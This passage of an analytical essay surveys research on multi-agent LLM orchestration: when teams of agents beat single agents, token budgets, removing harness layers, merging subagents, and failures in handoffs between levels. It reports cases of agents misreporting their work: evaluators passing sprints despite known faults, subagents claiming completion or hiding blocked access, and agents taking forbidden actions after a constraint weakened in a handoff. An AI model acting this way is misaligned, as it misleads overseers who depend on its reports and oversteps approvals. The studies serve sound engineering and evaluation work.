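GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. Its verifier kept rejecting usable evidence until the planner declined to answer, which happened on 15.5% of HybridDeepResearch tasks. One task was to determine whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Astra answered correctly in four calls when it worked alone. With orchestration, the verifier did not accept a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as a table of fraud reports, and after 41 calls the system reported that the answer could not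 be determined.

For the careful models, orchestration raised the score for following the expected steps by 11 points, while accuracy fell by 5. A developer who measured only whether the agents followed those steps would have missed the decline in accuracy.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues offer a rule for predicting when a team will help. They fitted a regression to their 260 configurations, and two of its terms determine the effect of adding agents:

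0.040 × N − 0.236 × P × N

N is the number of agents, on a logarithmic scale, and P is a single agent's success rate on the task. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average. The sum is positive if P is below 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Adding agents should help below that rate and hurt above it.

The threshold could be far from 45%, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The 0.236 estimate is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all the configurations coming from just six benchmarks. The full regression explains 37% of the variation in held-out configurations, while a much simpler one that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The full regression identified the best design for 87% of held-out configurations,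 but it had already been fitted to other configurations from the same benchmarks.

Sourati and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own data. Orchestration lowered accuracy in 13 of the 17 cases where a single agent scored above 45%, and raised it in 17 of the other 18. But the threshold can't explain why GPT-5.5 gained 35 points while Gemini, starting from nearly the same level, gained almost nothing.

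Yang and Shi point out a statistical trap in tests of this kind. The gain from a team is the team's score minus the single agent's score. If the single agent is lucky in one experiment, its score goes up and the apparent gain goes down by the same amount. High baselines will therefore tend to appear with low gains even if ability has no effect. Suppose β is the true slope of the gain against ability, and λ is the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real differences. The slope that a researcher finds will approach

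λβ − (1 − λ)

If β is zero and λ is 0.8, the slope is −0.2, so a model that scores ten points higher alone will seem to gain two points less from a team. To avoid this, Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on tasks other than those used to calculate the gain.

Yang and Shi tested the threshold on τ²-bench, in which an agent follows a written policy while serving a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The single agent was the benchmark's standard agent. In the team, an orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and an adviser answered questions about policy. All three used the same model. For each model and domain, they set the ceiling at four times the 75th percentile of the amount the single agent wrote in a conversation. The agents shared a single allowance. When little of it remained, the harness told them to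 wrap up, and when almost none remained, the conversation ended.

The study covered about 7,950 conversations. Thirteen combinations of model and domain passed the basic technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in twelve of them and tied in one, with an average loss of 28 points over the twelve combinations in the main analysis. In ten combinations, the single agent scored clearly above 45%, and the rule correctly predicted that the team would do worse. In two, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, and the rule predicted a gain, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 points.

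Conversations that ran out of budget accounted for about three-quarters of the loss. Removing the budget limit on three of the weakest combinations brought two of them level with the single agent, while the third stayed ten points behind. One of those two wrote 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. Wrongful changes to the database fell from 55 with the single agent to 43 with the team, in 1,950 conversations per design, which is not a clear reduction. Cases in which the agent failed to make any required change rose from 126 to 268.

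A flaw in the team makes these results hard to generalise. Its orchestrator had no access to the definitions of the database agent's tools. As a result, 13% of its orders to change something named a tool that didn't exist, 19% used the wrong argument names, and only 25% went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix and rerun any team for which this last figure was below 90%. They built a fix that raised it to 72% in a trial with 18 orders, but did not repeat the main experiment with it. A better handoff might have prevented part of the loss.

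The choice of simulated customer also mattered. In the combination closest to 45%, GPT-5 nano on airline tasks, the team gained a statistically unclear 3 points when GPT-5.2 played the customer and 10 points when GPT-4.1 did. The experiment neither confirms nor refutes a link between ability and gain. The slope of the gain against ability was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to 0.68, which is compatible with a steep decline, no relationship or a rise. These results are a good reason to test the 45% rule on a new kind of work before applying it.

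### The number of workers

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) varied only how many workers shared a fixed set of subtasks. The task was to work out the value-added tax on a sale, often between countries. This takes five decisions: what kind of product it is, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether an exemption applies, and whether the buyer must account for the tax instead of the seller. A program that used no language model assigned the decisions to one, two, three or five workers and checked the format of their results. Each arrangement handled 40 artificial cases five times.

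| Design | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no orchestrator | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

Failures began at a different step as the workers' jobs became narrower. In 30 of the single agent's 49 failures, the first mistake was in choosing the country. With five workers, 39 of 46 failures began at the last decision, where one worker combined the other workers' results. Designs with two or three workers had the fewest errors overall.

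These differences may be due to chance. Two workers did not beat five by a statistically clear margin, and none of the four main comparisons was significant after Santos corrected for multiple tests. Santos also gave the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples, to bring its token use close to that of two workers. With this prompt, the single agent reached 76.5% using 13,230 tokens. That was 6.5 points behind two workers, but the 95% interval ran from 16.5 points behind to 2.5 points ahead. The two workers' advantage could therefore come from their larger token budget, though the 6.5-point gap suggests otherwise.

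An unplanned result raises the same issue. In a separate test, Santos made one worker call time out in each case, forcing the program to restart it. The design with one worker then scored 88%, higher than any team in the main experiment, while using about 33,000 tokens per case. It is unclear why restarting helped so much, but the result suggests that extra tokens are sometimes more useful for a fresh attempt than for dividing the work more finely.

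Santos also replaced one worker's output with a false record in the correct format. Every design became less accurate, and those that divided the work most finely lost the most accuracy. A worker that received only the false record had nothing to compare it with.

### A second level of delegation

None of these experiments adds a second level of planners below the first, so their results may not hold for designs that have one. OrgAgent has three layers, but they are stages that each answer passes through, and no planner directs another.

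Recursive language models, a design from 2025, are convenient for studying depth. The harness stores a long input outside the context window, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that searches the input, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece. The answers go back into variables, so the top-level model needs to read only the ones it selects. The recursion has a depth of one if the called models answer directly, and two or more if they can write code and make calls of their own. For the checkout, the top-level model might divide a month of server logs by day, and at depth two each call could divide its day by hour.

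A fair test of depth would give the same model the same inputs at depths zero, one and two, with the same total budget. The budget matters even more here than in the comparisons above. If each call above the lowest level divides its input into 20 pieces, a depth-one run makes 20 subcalls and a depth-two run makes 420. Without a fixed budget, an improvement at depth two could come from making 21 times as many subcalls.

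The extra levels in AdaPlan-H's outlines added little, but those outlines were for a single agent. Cursor used planners that directed other planners but never compared them with a single level of planners on the same task. The main argument for a second level is therefore that some jobs are too large for one planner to keep track of, and none of the controlled experiments tested a job that large.

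### How the results fit together

Dependence between subtasks explains part of the pattern. Teams did best on financial questions whose parts different agents could research separately, and worst on crafting, where each move depends on the one before. The careful models lost accuracy only when they had to carry findings from a database to documents and the web. In the tax experiment, the most finely divided team's errors were concentrated at the step that needed all the earlier results.

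Sourati and colleagues gave every model the same questions, and orchestration helped some models and hurt others. The models' habits explain this difference, since the task was the same for all of them. A planner helps most when it makes a model do something useful that the model wouldn't have done alone. Before adding one, a developer can check a sample of single-agent runs and count how often the agent answers without using a tool. Ten randomly chosen runs were enough for Sourati and colleagues to place a model in the right group about 82% of the time. If an agent answers without consulting the evidence, it's worth trying a higher reasoning setting or a stricter prompt before adding more agents.

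Studies of similar tasks can disagree because they set different budgets. OrgAgent beat a single agent on MuSiQue with four to five times as many tokens, while Tran and Kiela's planners lost to a single agent on the same benchmark when both had equal thinking budgets. GPT-5.5 is the main exception, since it did far better with a planner than alone with the same number of calls. An equal budget lets both designs do the same amount of work, but a single agent may waste its share. The best comparison therefore gives the single agent a reasonable way to use the extra budget, such as making a fresh attempt or reviewing its own work.

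The checkout agent already runs a benchmark before it reports, so it behaves like the careful models. On this evidence, an orchestrator probably wouldn't make its work more accurate, and one that gave its workers incomplete instructions could make it worse. An orchestrator might still help it finish sooner. These experiments mostly measured accuracy, and the tax workers, which handled most of their decisions in sequence, became slower as more were added. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the several-fold speedup Moonshot reported for broad searches.

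## Which layers stop paying as models improve

Orchestration made GPT-5.4 more accurate, but turning on reasoning helped it more and cost about the same. Other layers may make up for weaknesses that a better model or setting removes. An engineer at Anthropic argued in 2026 that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone. If that assumption is wrong from the start, or becomes wrong with a new model, the layer adds cost without improving the work. The engineer tested this by building a harness with several layers and then removing them.

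### Three agents build a game maker

The work began with an older harness for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which one agent turned a specification into a task list and another built the features one at a time. As its context window filled up, Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early, which the engineer calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this because the same agent carried on with a shortened history, so the harness used context resets instead. It cleared the window completely and started a new agent with written notes on the current state and the next steps.

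Agents also praised their own work when it was plainly mediocre. The engineer first dealt with this in website design, where no test can settle whether a page is good. A generator agent made a page, and an evaluator agent opened it in a browser and graded its design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The generator then revised the page. This went on for 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, though the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first version was better than what the model made without the grading criteria, so part of the benefit came from the criteria, which a single agent could have used.

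For whole applications, the engineer used three agents, at first all running Claude Opus 4.5:

1. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It left out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would have affected all the later work.
2. The generator built the application in sprints, each covering one feature.
3. The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and checked the state of its database. It graded each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

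Before writing any code for a sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what "done" would mean. The agreement for the level editor sprint had 27 criteria. These agreements served the same purpose as the completion contract in a goal loop, except that one agent drafted the terms and another had to accept them.

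The main test was to build a program for making simple video games, with a level editor, a tool for drawing characters and a mode for playing the result. Opus 4.5 working alone produced something that looked right, but the characters didn't respond to the controls because the code defining them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. In the harness, the planner turned the same request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the engineer could play the resulting game. It still had faults, including a wall too high to jump over. The harness run cost over 20 times as much as the solo run.

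We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the layers, because the harness run had a more ambitious specification, a separate tester and a far larger budget. With the same budget, a single agent could have made many attempts, or spent longer playing its own game and fixing the controls. The engineer doesn't report trying either.

The evaluator also needed a lot of human work. In early runs, it found real faults, rated them unimportant and approved the sprint anyway. The engineer read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt, repeating this several times before the grades were reasonable.

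### Removing the layers

The engineer first cut the harness back drastically. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which missing parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work. The table also includes the context resets, which the engineer had already left out of the three-agent harness.

| Layer | Weakness it made up for | What happened to it |
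|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 finished early as its window filled up | Dropped with Opus 4.5, which had largely lost the habit |
| Sprints | The model lost coherence on long builds | Dropped with Opus 4.6, which then built for over two hours without them |
| Planner | The generator started without a specification and attempted too little | Kept |
| Evaluator | The generator missed faults and left features unfinished | Moved to the end of the build, and worth its cost only near the limit of the model's ability |

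With the simpler harness, Opus 4.6 built a browser-based music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps. In its first report, it noted that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in its second, that the record button didn't capture any sound. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music because Claude can't hear.

The evaluator became less valuable on tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, because there were fewer faults to find. Suppose an evaluator catches half of all failures. If the generator fails on 10% of subtasks, the evaluator catches ten failures in every 200 subtasks. If a better generator fails on 1%, the evaluator catches only one, but each check costs as much as before.

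This is one engineer's account of a few runs, judged mostly by looking at the results. The two main runs used different models to build different programs, so comparing their costs wouldn't show what the removals saved. Opus 4.6 may also have managed without sprints for reasons that don't apply to other tasks. The generator built fewer features without the planner, which matters if the user wants an ambitious product from one sentence. The user of the checkout agent has already specified 120 ms, so a planner that expanded the request would probably get in the way.

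A layer can also be a mistake from the beginning, as Cursor's integrator seems to have been.

### Separate reviewers

A reviewer with a fresh context window may stay useful for longer than sprints did. Cognition makes a coding agent, Devin, and a separate review agent. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that Devin writes. About 58% of these bugs are severe ones, such as logic errors and security holes.

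Cognition got the best results when the two agents shared no context beforehand. Yan's first explanation is that the reviewer has to work out what the code does without seeing the user's instructions, so it may question an insecure design that the user requested and Devin accepted. The second is that the reviewer has a much shorter context than an agent that has been coding for hours, which helps it notice details. Devin then uses the user's instructions to decide which findings to act on. Without this step, the two agents could get stuck in a loop or do work that the user never wanted.

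Willison, by contrast, wrote in a March 2026 guide that the main agent can review its own output perfectly well if it has tokens to spare, and that subagents are mainly useful for keeping material out of its context window. Yan's figures don't settle this, because he doesn't report how many of the same bugs Devin would have found by checking its own work, or how many of the reviewer's findings were false alarms. The benefit of a short context may shrink as models get better at using long ones. The benefit of not knowing the user's instructions doesn't depend on models using long contexts poorly, so it may last longer.

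### Folding subagents into one agent

Anthropic's *Building agents* (Diane Sarkis, 22 October 2026) advises companies to consider merging routers, planners and subject-specific subagents into one main agent. A router classifies each request and sends it to the right specialist. The merged agent loads skills and tools only when it needs them. Sarkis writes that many proposed designs contain structure the model no longer needs. In those cases, one clear system prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would often cover most of the work.

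According to the article, the trouble often starts with the way a company is organised. Each team builds an agent for its own product, and a central team puts an orchestrator on top. The hierarchy of agents then copies the organisation chart, an example of Conway's law, the observation that organisations tend to design systems that mirror their own structure. Anthropic lists several problems that follow:

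- Details get lost when agents pass work to one another.
- Companies can end up with hundreds of overlapping subagents that nobody owns.
- Every team adds a sentence to the system prompt until the rules conflict.
- Each team tests its own subtask, and nobody maintains a test of the whole.
- Every extra step makes the user wait longer.

Merging the agents won't fix all of these problems. A single agent's prompt can fill up with conflicting rules just as easily, and may fill up faster if a dozen teams can edit it. Somebody still has to own the prompt and test the whole product.

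The main evidence comes from *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026), an earlier Anthropic article on shopping agents. It reports that across several companies, one agent with skills beat both a single enormous prompt and a team of subagents on quality, often at lower cost and with less delay. Shazal and Koen wrote in September that this happened "consistently", while Sarkis wrote "frequently" in October. Neither article gives scores, the number of companies or the tasks, though the October article reports that one unnamed customer's single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the October article, points out that the article also promotes Anthropic's own migration tools.

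The explanation is more persuasive than the data. When a customer is shopping, the main agent has the cart, the customer's preferences and the conversation so far. A subagent that handles returns might need the cart, the order history and the product catalogue, so the main agent has to pass all of this on or risk a poor answer. Shazal and Koen write that each handoff can use several times as many tokens and add seconds of delay. A skill avoids this because its instructions go to the main agent, which already has the history.

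Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations:

- A single agent does measurably worse because its context is too full.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context window that nobody needs afterwards.
- A single agent keeps choosing the wrong tools, or its system prompt contains conflicting instructions.

Shazal and Koen add the case of a pharmacy or bank that already has a specialised agent with its own legal controls. They recommend letting that agent take over the conversation until the task is done, because otherwise the main agent would have to pass information back and forth at every turn.

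Agents can also fail to load the skills they need. PagerDuty, which makes software for handling technical emergencies, tested splitting its coding standards into separate skills for different areas. Quality was the same as long as the right skill loaded. But in a few trials the agent loaded no skill and worked without the standards, and nothing alerted the user. Merging subagents may therefore remove the risk of a bad handoff but add the risk that a skill doesn't load. Shazal and Koen suggest putting instructions in the system prompt if they apply to at least a third of requests, and always keeping safety and legal rules there. If the harness can predict which skill a user will need, for example from the page they are on, it can load the skill itself.

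*Do More Agents Help?* (Tao Lin, 2026) supports part of the advice with a controlled comparison of six multi-agent systems and a single agent, all using GPT-4.1, on ten benchmarks. At most one of the six did better than the single agent on average. The other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower and cost more for the accuracy they achieved. In a separate test, a system modelled on Claude Code, which creates its workflow while it runs, scored 66.7% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The best system that didn't use Claude had a fixed team and scored more than 20 points lower. The difference in models could explain much of this gap, so the result is weak evidence for letting the model choose the structure.

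### Sierra and OpenHands

In *AI-pilling our company*, Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, describes starting in 2026 with four agents for its own employees, one each for support, data analysis, engineering and sales. Employees had to remember which agent did what. The bigger problem with dividing agents by department was that important work, such as launching a product, involves several departments at once. Sierra merged the four into one agent, Pinecone, which works out which systems to use for each request.

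Between March and the time of writing, Pinecone ran more than 75,000 sessions for over 600 people, and 70% of Sierra's pull requests now go through it. Sierra acknowledges that these figures measure activity and that it doesn't yet have a good way to measure results. Employees use the merged agent, but we can't tell from these figures whether it does better work than the four it replaced.

Pinecone isn't necessarily flat either. It runs on Claude Code and Codex, both of which can start subagents, and Sierra says employees use it to create and organise their own agents. Sierra got rid of the division by department but may still divide individual tasks among agents.

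The argument for single agents is older than skills. Neubig made it in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were current, based on his work on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. His example of a multi-agent design was CodeR, which fixed software with a manager and four specialists that reproduced the error, located it, edited the code and verified the fix. All five used the same model with different prompts and tools. The verifier didn't have the tools to check whether another specialist had located the right fault, and it might have only a summary of what the others had learned. Developers also had to maintain five prompts.

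OpenHands instead gave one agent general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web, and combined all the prompts into one. Neubig recognised that long prompts cost more and could distract the model. He suggested retrieving instructions only when the agent needed them, roughly as skills do now, though he considered this an open research question at the time.

Neubig would still use several agents when one has access to private information or when they represent different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) later tested the second case by simulating groups of users who shared things like a computing budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. People with conflicting interests may still prefer their own agents, but these results suggest that separate agents won't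 improve coordination.

### Where developers are adding layers

Coding tools have meanwhile gained more ways to run many agents. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes teams of sessions that Claude starts and supervises. Claude Code can also write a script that runs up to 1,000 subagents in the background, according to Agentic AI Overview's *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's tools. The script holds the plan, so the main agent doesn't have to keep it in its context window. Research systems also use subagents, on a smaller scale, and Anthropic's October article cites the company's own multi-agent research system as a good use of them.

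Better models are part of the reason. Schmid (2026), in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, argues that better planning and tool use have made some previously fragile designs practical, such as agents that message each other directly. Yan has partly changed his mind. Ten months before his 2026 article, he advised most people against building multi-agent systems, but Cognition now has a manager agent that divides large jobs among other Devins. Making this reliable took considerable work because managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't read and acted as if the other agents had the same context.

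Yan still warns against letting several agents make changes at the same time, because each makes small decisions about style and unusual cases that may conflict. Most of Cognition's successful designs have one agent write the code while others review or advise. He also thinks the best-known demonstrations with large groups of agents, such as building a browser or a compiler, are misleading because it's easy to check whether those programs work. Most software also needs judgements about what users want.

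The two trends mostly concern different kinds of tasks. Companies are merging agents that serve one continuous conversation, where nearly every step depends on what came before. They are adding agents for broad searches and large programming jobs with parts that agents can work on separately. This fits *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, which found that the structure of a task determines how much a team of agents can gain.

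The trends do conflict in building whole applications, where Anthropic's engineer removed layers and other developers are adding them. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on such work, alone and in teams, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the model alone, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for Sol at medium effort. Vals AI concludes that a team can help, but that developers should also consider a higher reasoning setting.

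A layer is most likely to become unnecessary if it compensates for a weakness in the model, such as stopping too early or starting without a plan. Layers that run work in parallel or separate permissions may still be needed with a more capable model. One agent working in sequence can't process thirty videos at once, however good it is, and a company may not want the agent that talks to customers to have access to payment keys. Even then, the benefit has to justify the extra layer. In *Building an internal agent*, the developer Will Larson says he repeatedly thought he needed subagents, then found a simpler solution. He built them anyway and found them useful mainly when ordinary code had to call a model for one specific decision.

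### Testing whether a layer is worth its cost

The only reliable way to find out whether a layer helps is to remove it and measure the final result. The following procedure combines the methods of Anthropic's engineer with the advice for merging subagents that Cornelißen summarises and Shazal and Koen's advice on tests:

1. Collect complete tasks with a clear way to judge the result. Anthropic suggests ten to begin with, while Shazal and Koen recommend 50 to 100 for each kind of user request. Include long, messy histories and requests that involve more than one specialist.
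2. Run the current system several times on each task, and record success, cost and time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a fault appeared in only one of two runs.
3. Remove one layer and keep the model, tools and other layers the same. To merge a subagent, first let the main agent call it as a tool while keeping control of the conversation. Then turn its prompt into a skill and give its tools to the main agent. Subagents that wait for each other's results or use the same data are good ones to start with.
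4. Adjust the remaining prompts, since they were written for the old design, and run the same tasks again.
5. Look at which tasks changed from success to failure or back, as well as the average. In another of Anthropic's examples, a merged support agent became faster but started answering questions about delivery dates without looking them up.
6. Restore the layer if the loss matters more than the saving. Otherwise leave it out and test the next one.
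7. Compare the final system with the original, and repeat the process when a new model arrives.

The comparison in step 7 is necessary because layers can overlap. If two verifiers catch the same errors, removing either one will seem harmless, even though removing both may let those errors through.

Ten tasks are enough to discover that something has broken, but not to measure a small difference between two designs. If both succeed about 80% of the time and each gets 100 independent runs, the measured difference is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. With ten runs each, it is uncertain by about 35 points. Using the same tasks for both designs usually narrows these ranges somewhat.

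The results can then give a price for each extra success. If a layer raises the cost of a run by ΔC and the success rate by Δp, each additional success costs

ΔC / Δp

Suppose the nested checkout agent costs $6 per run and succeeds 90% of the time, while the flat one costs $2 and succeeds 80% of the time. Each additional success costs $4 / 0.1 = $40. The extra layer is worth having if a failure would cost the shop more than $40, for example because a developer would have to finish the job, but not if the shop can run the flat agent again for $2 after its benchmark detects a failure.

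Success here has to mean reaching the shop's whole goal. If the shop instead counted how often the database branch met its own 50 ms target, the planner would look useful even when the checkout was still too slow. Careful models showed the same problem under orchestration. They followed the expected steps more closely but gave fewer correct answers.

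## Failures in passing goals between levels

All three branches of the nested checkout can report success while p95 latency is still 140 ms. The error may have occurred as the user's goal passed down to the workers, if the planner assigned the wrong subtask; as results passed back up to the user, if a worker left a problem out of its report; or between agents on the same level, if two workers undid each other's changes. The remedy depends on which of these happened, because a more honest report won't help a worker that received the wrong task. Agents that work alone make some of the same mistakes, so nesting doesn't always cause a nested system's failures.

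### Going down: the wrong task, done correctly

An orchestrator usually hands a subtask to a subagent in ordinary language. *SemaClaw* contrasts this with a typed contract, where software could reject a request that lacked a required field. A request in ordinary language has no such check, so the subagent depends on the orchestrator's wording.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, had four models look up simple facts, such as the publication years of five books or the growth rates of four economies. In one design, a single agent searched the web; in the other, an orchestrator without web access had to give the items to subagents running the same model. Both designs averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before the models' training data ended. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegating system 66%, even though delegation allowed more searches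 in total.

One of the newer items was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 had only the title, and it asked its subagent for the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent gave the song's correct year, 2015. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it often told the subagent what kind of work a title was. For the new books, it was right only 6% of the time, compared with 63% when it added the same detail to its own searches.

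A single agent that guesses wrong still has the user's question when the search results arrive, whereas a subagent has only the guess passed to it. In another case, GPT-5 asked a subagent for the year of a film called *The Calamity Club*. The subagent came across the correct work, a 2026 novel, three times but guessed 1913, and GPT-5 accepted the answer.

*RobotUse* (2026), a design for agents that control robots, lets a subagent return early if it can't make progress without reconsidering the subgoal. This helps when the subagent can tell that something is wrong, but it wouldn't have helped with the song, which was easy to find. In such cases, the planner can quote the user's words exactly and mark anything it adds as a guess.

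### Constraints that lose their force

A handoff can also mention a constraint without making the next agent obey it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the summary needs a security review first. One agent notices that the approval is missing, but the handoff describes the approval as a formality that can wait, and the next agent asks to send the summary.

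Sun and colleagues tested this on artificial office tasks. In every run, a reviewing agent had already identified the missing requirement, so if it was lost later, the handoff was the cause. The table shows some of the results.

| How the requirement was passed on | Requirement lost its force | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, with the handoff's structure kept | 27.8% | 0% |
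| Placed after an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Summarised several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval left for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Sun and colleagues restored four things to 64 handoffs, most of which were damaged: an explicit order to stop, the missing condition, who could approve the action, and what the agent could do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, the order to stop appeared to matter more than the missing condition. Adding only the order also brought the rate to zero, while adding only the condition left it at 73.4%.

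Telling the next agent to check its authorisation worked almost as well, with 1.6% forbidden actions, but it did not correct the handoff, so any other agent that read it would receive the same weakened requirement. These rates may be higher than in real use, because the prompt told the receiving agent to treat mere caveats as non-binding. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how requirements weaken than of how often agents break rules. In the shop, "ask before adding a dependency" could easily become a note that someone should review the new caching library later.

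### Plans that nobody revises

A sensible plan can prove wrong once a worker opens the first page. Aghzal, Stein and Yao examined three skills separately in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), using 104 tasks on live websites: dividing the task into subgoals, carrying out each one with clicks and typing, and replanning when one failed.

One test isolated execution by giving the agents plans based on the steps that human experts had marked as essential. With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal on 38.5% of tasks and succeeded on 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. The agents therefore fail most at low-level execution. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the links it tried to open directly didn't exist.

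The model's own plans instead had too many steps. They left out only 4.2% of the experts' steps, but 29.4% of the steps they included had no match in the experts' plans, and they averaged 5.5 subgoals compared with the experts' 3.0. The longer plans also led to more actions, an average of 11.9 instead of 7.1. Having the model write its plans in PDDL, a formal planning language, shortened them to an average of 4.4 subgoals and brought the success rate close to that of the experts' plans.

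Aghzal and colleagues then let the agent replan once, either continuing from its last completed subgoal or starting again with a new plan. This raised success substantially, although the new plans resembled the experts' plans less than the original ones had. By then the agent had explored the site, so it could write subgoals that matched it.

Another planning layer would do little for these agents, because nearly two-thirds of the tasks failed even with expert plans. A second planner might also split subgoals that were already too small. Better tools for finding and clicking the right element would address the larger problem, and so would letting the worker send a failed plan back to the planner. However, Aghzal and colleagues tested only small models that read pages as text, and GPT-5 nano also judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

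The weak point can differ in other kinds of work. Poor division of goals into subtasks caused few of ReAcTree's failures, which agrees with the web study. But a bad plan or policy was at fault in more than half of the failed multi-agent runs that Claude annotated for Wang and colleagues. It therefore helps to find out which level is failing before deciding where to add anything.

### Coming up: doubts that never reach the planner

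A subagent's final message usually leaves out most of what happened. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment, an orchestrator sent a subagent to the World Bank's website for growth figures. The site blocked automated access, but the subagent didn't mention this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. When a page failed to load, single agents, which could see the error and try another source, still got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate.

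Stojanovska and colleagues instructed subagents to report failed searches, but this brought only limited gains. The orchestrator still has to use the report sensibly. In *RobotUse*, subagents report the outcome, the reason for it, any revisions they made and any unresolved issues. A checkout worker using this format might write that database time fell to 48 ms, but that it had measured this only with an empty cache.

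Agents can also report a subtask as complete when it isn't. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess program written by ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as programmer and reviewer. The reviewers checked that the code compiled but didn't test it against the rules of chess, so a faulty game passed. A verifier adds little protection if it checks something easier than the goal. Lenient verifiers were also a problem in the controlled comparisons.

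A later agent may then treat the unchecked result as fact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability even though no later stage had checked whether the earlier evidence had substance.

The remedy in ChatDev was to keep returning the work for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review. The number of correct programs rose from 8 (25.0%) to 13 (40.6%), which is a useful gain, but the set had only 32 programs.

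### Parts that work separately but not together

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build other AI agents, includes a failure caused by a missing field name. The finished agent was supposed to review contracts, which would arrive in a field called `file_data`. The orchestrator had this name but did not pass it to the coding subagent. The subagent wrote a program that looked for the contract under `content`, `data` or `b64` and therefore never found it.

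A detail lost in passing the goal down to a subagent caused the fault, which appeared only when the parts had to work together. The same kind of loss affected 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). This is a minimum, because a detail that reached the subagent only after it had written the code was counted as a coding error. On compliance reviews, where most of the losses occurred, affected builds averaged a score of 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others.

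Testing each part separately can miss mismatches between them. If one worker's checkout code returns prices in cents and another's expects euros, both can pass tests that use their own units. The handoff should therefore specify the exact names, units and formats that the parts share, and someone has to run the assembled checkout on a realistic order.

### Across: duplicated work and conflicting edits

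Agents duplicate work when they don't know what others have already done, and this can happen even with a single orchestrator in charge. Stojanovska and colleagues found that GPT-5 re-delegated up to 54% of tasks in one set of questions about growth rates. Across all four models, orchestrators asked again after 6.4% of correct answers on older facts and 8.8% on newer ones. These repeats weren't needed to get the right answer, though a second opinion can be worth having. Prohibiting repeated searches brought only limited gains.

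*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project that used agents to write computer-checked mathematics. Its orchestrator can attach background files to a new subagent's task. One file might list statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. Another might contain an earlier agent's notes on useful lemmas, so that the agent writing the proof doesn't have to search for them again.

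The clearest case of conflicting edits is Cursor's SQLite project, where Cursor responded by adding shared design records and a neutral agent to handle merge conflicts. Such conflicts can also arise without several levels. When Cursor's agents worked as equals, they got in one another's way and avoided difficult tasks.

### What the Berkeley taxonomy counts

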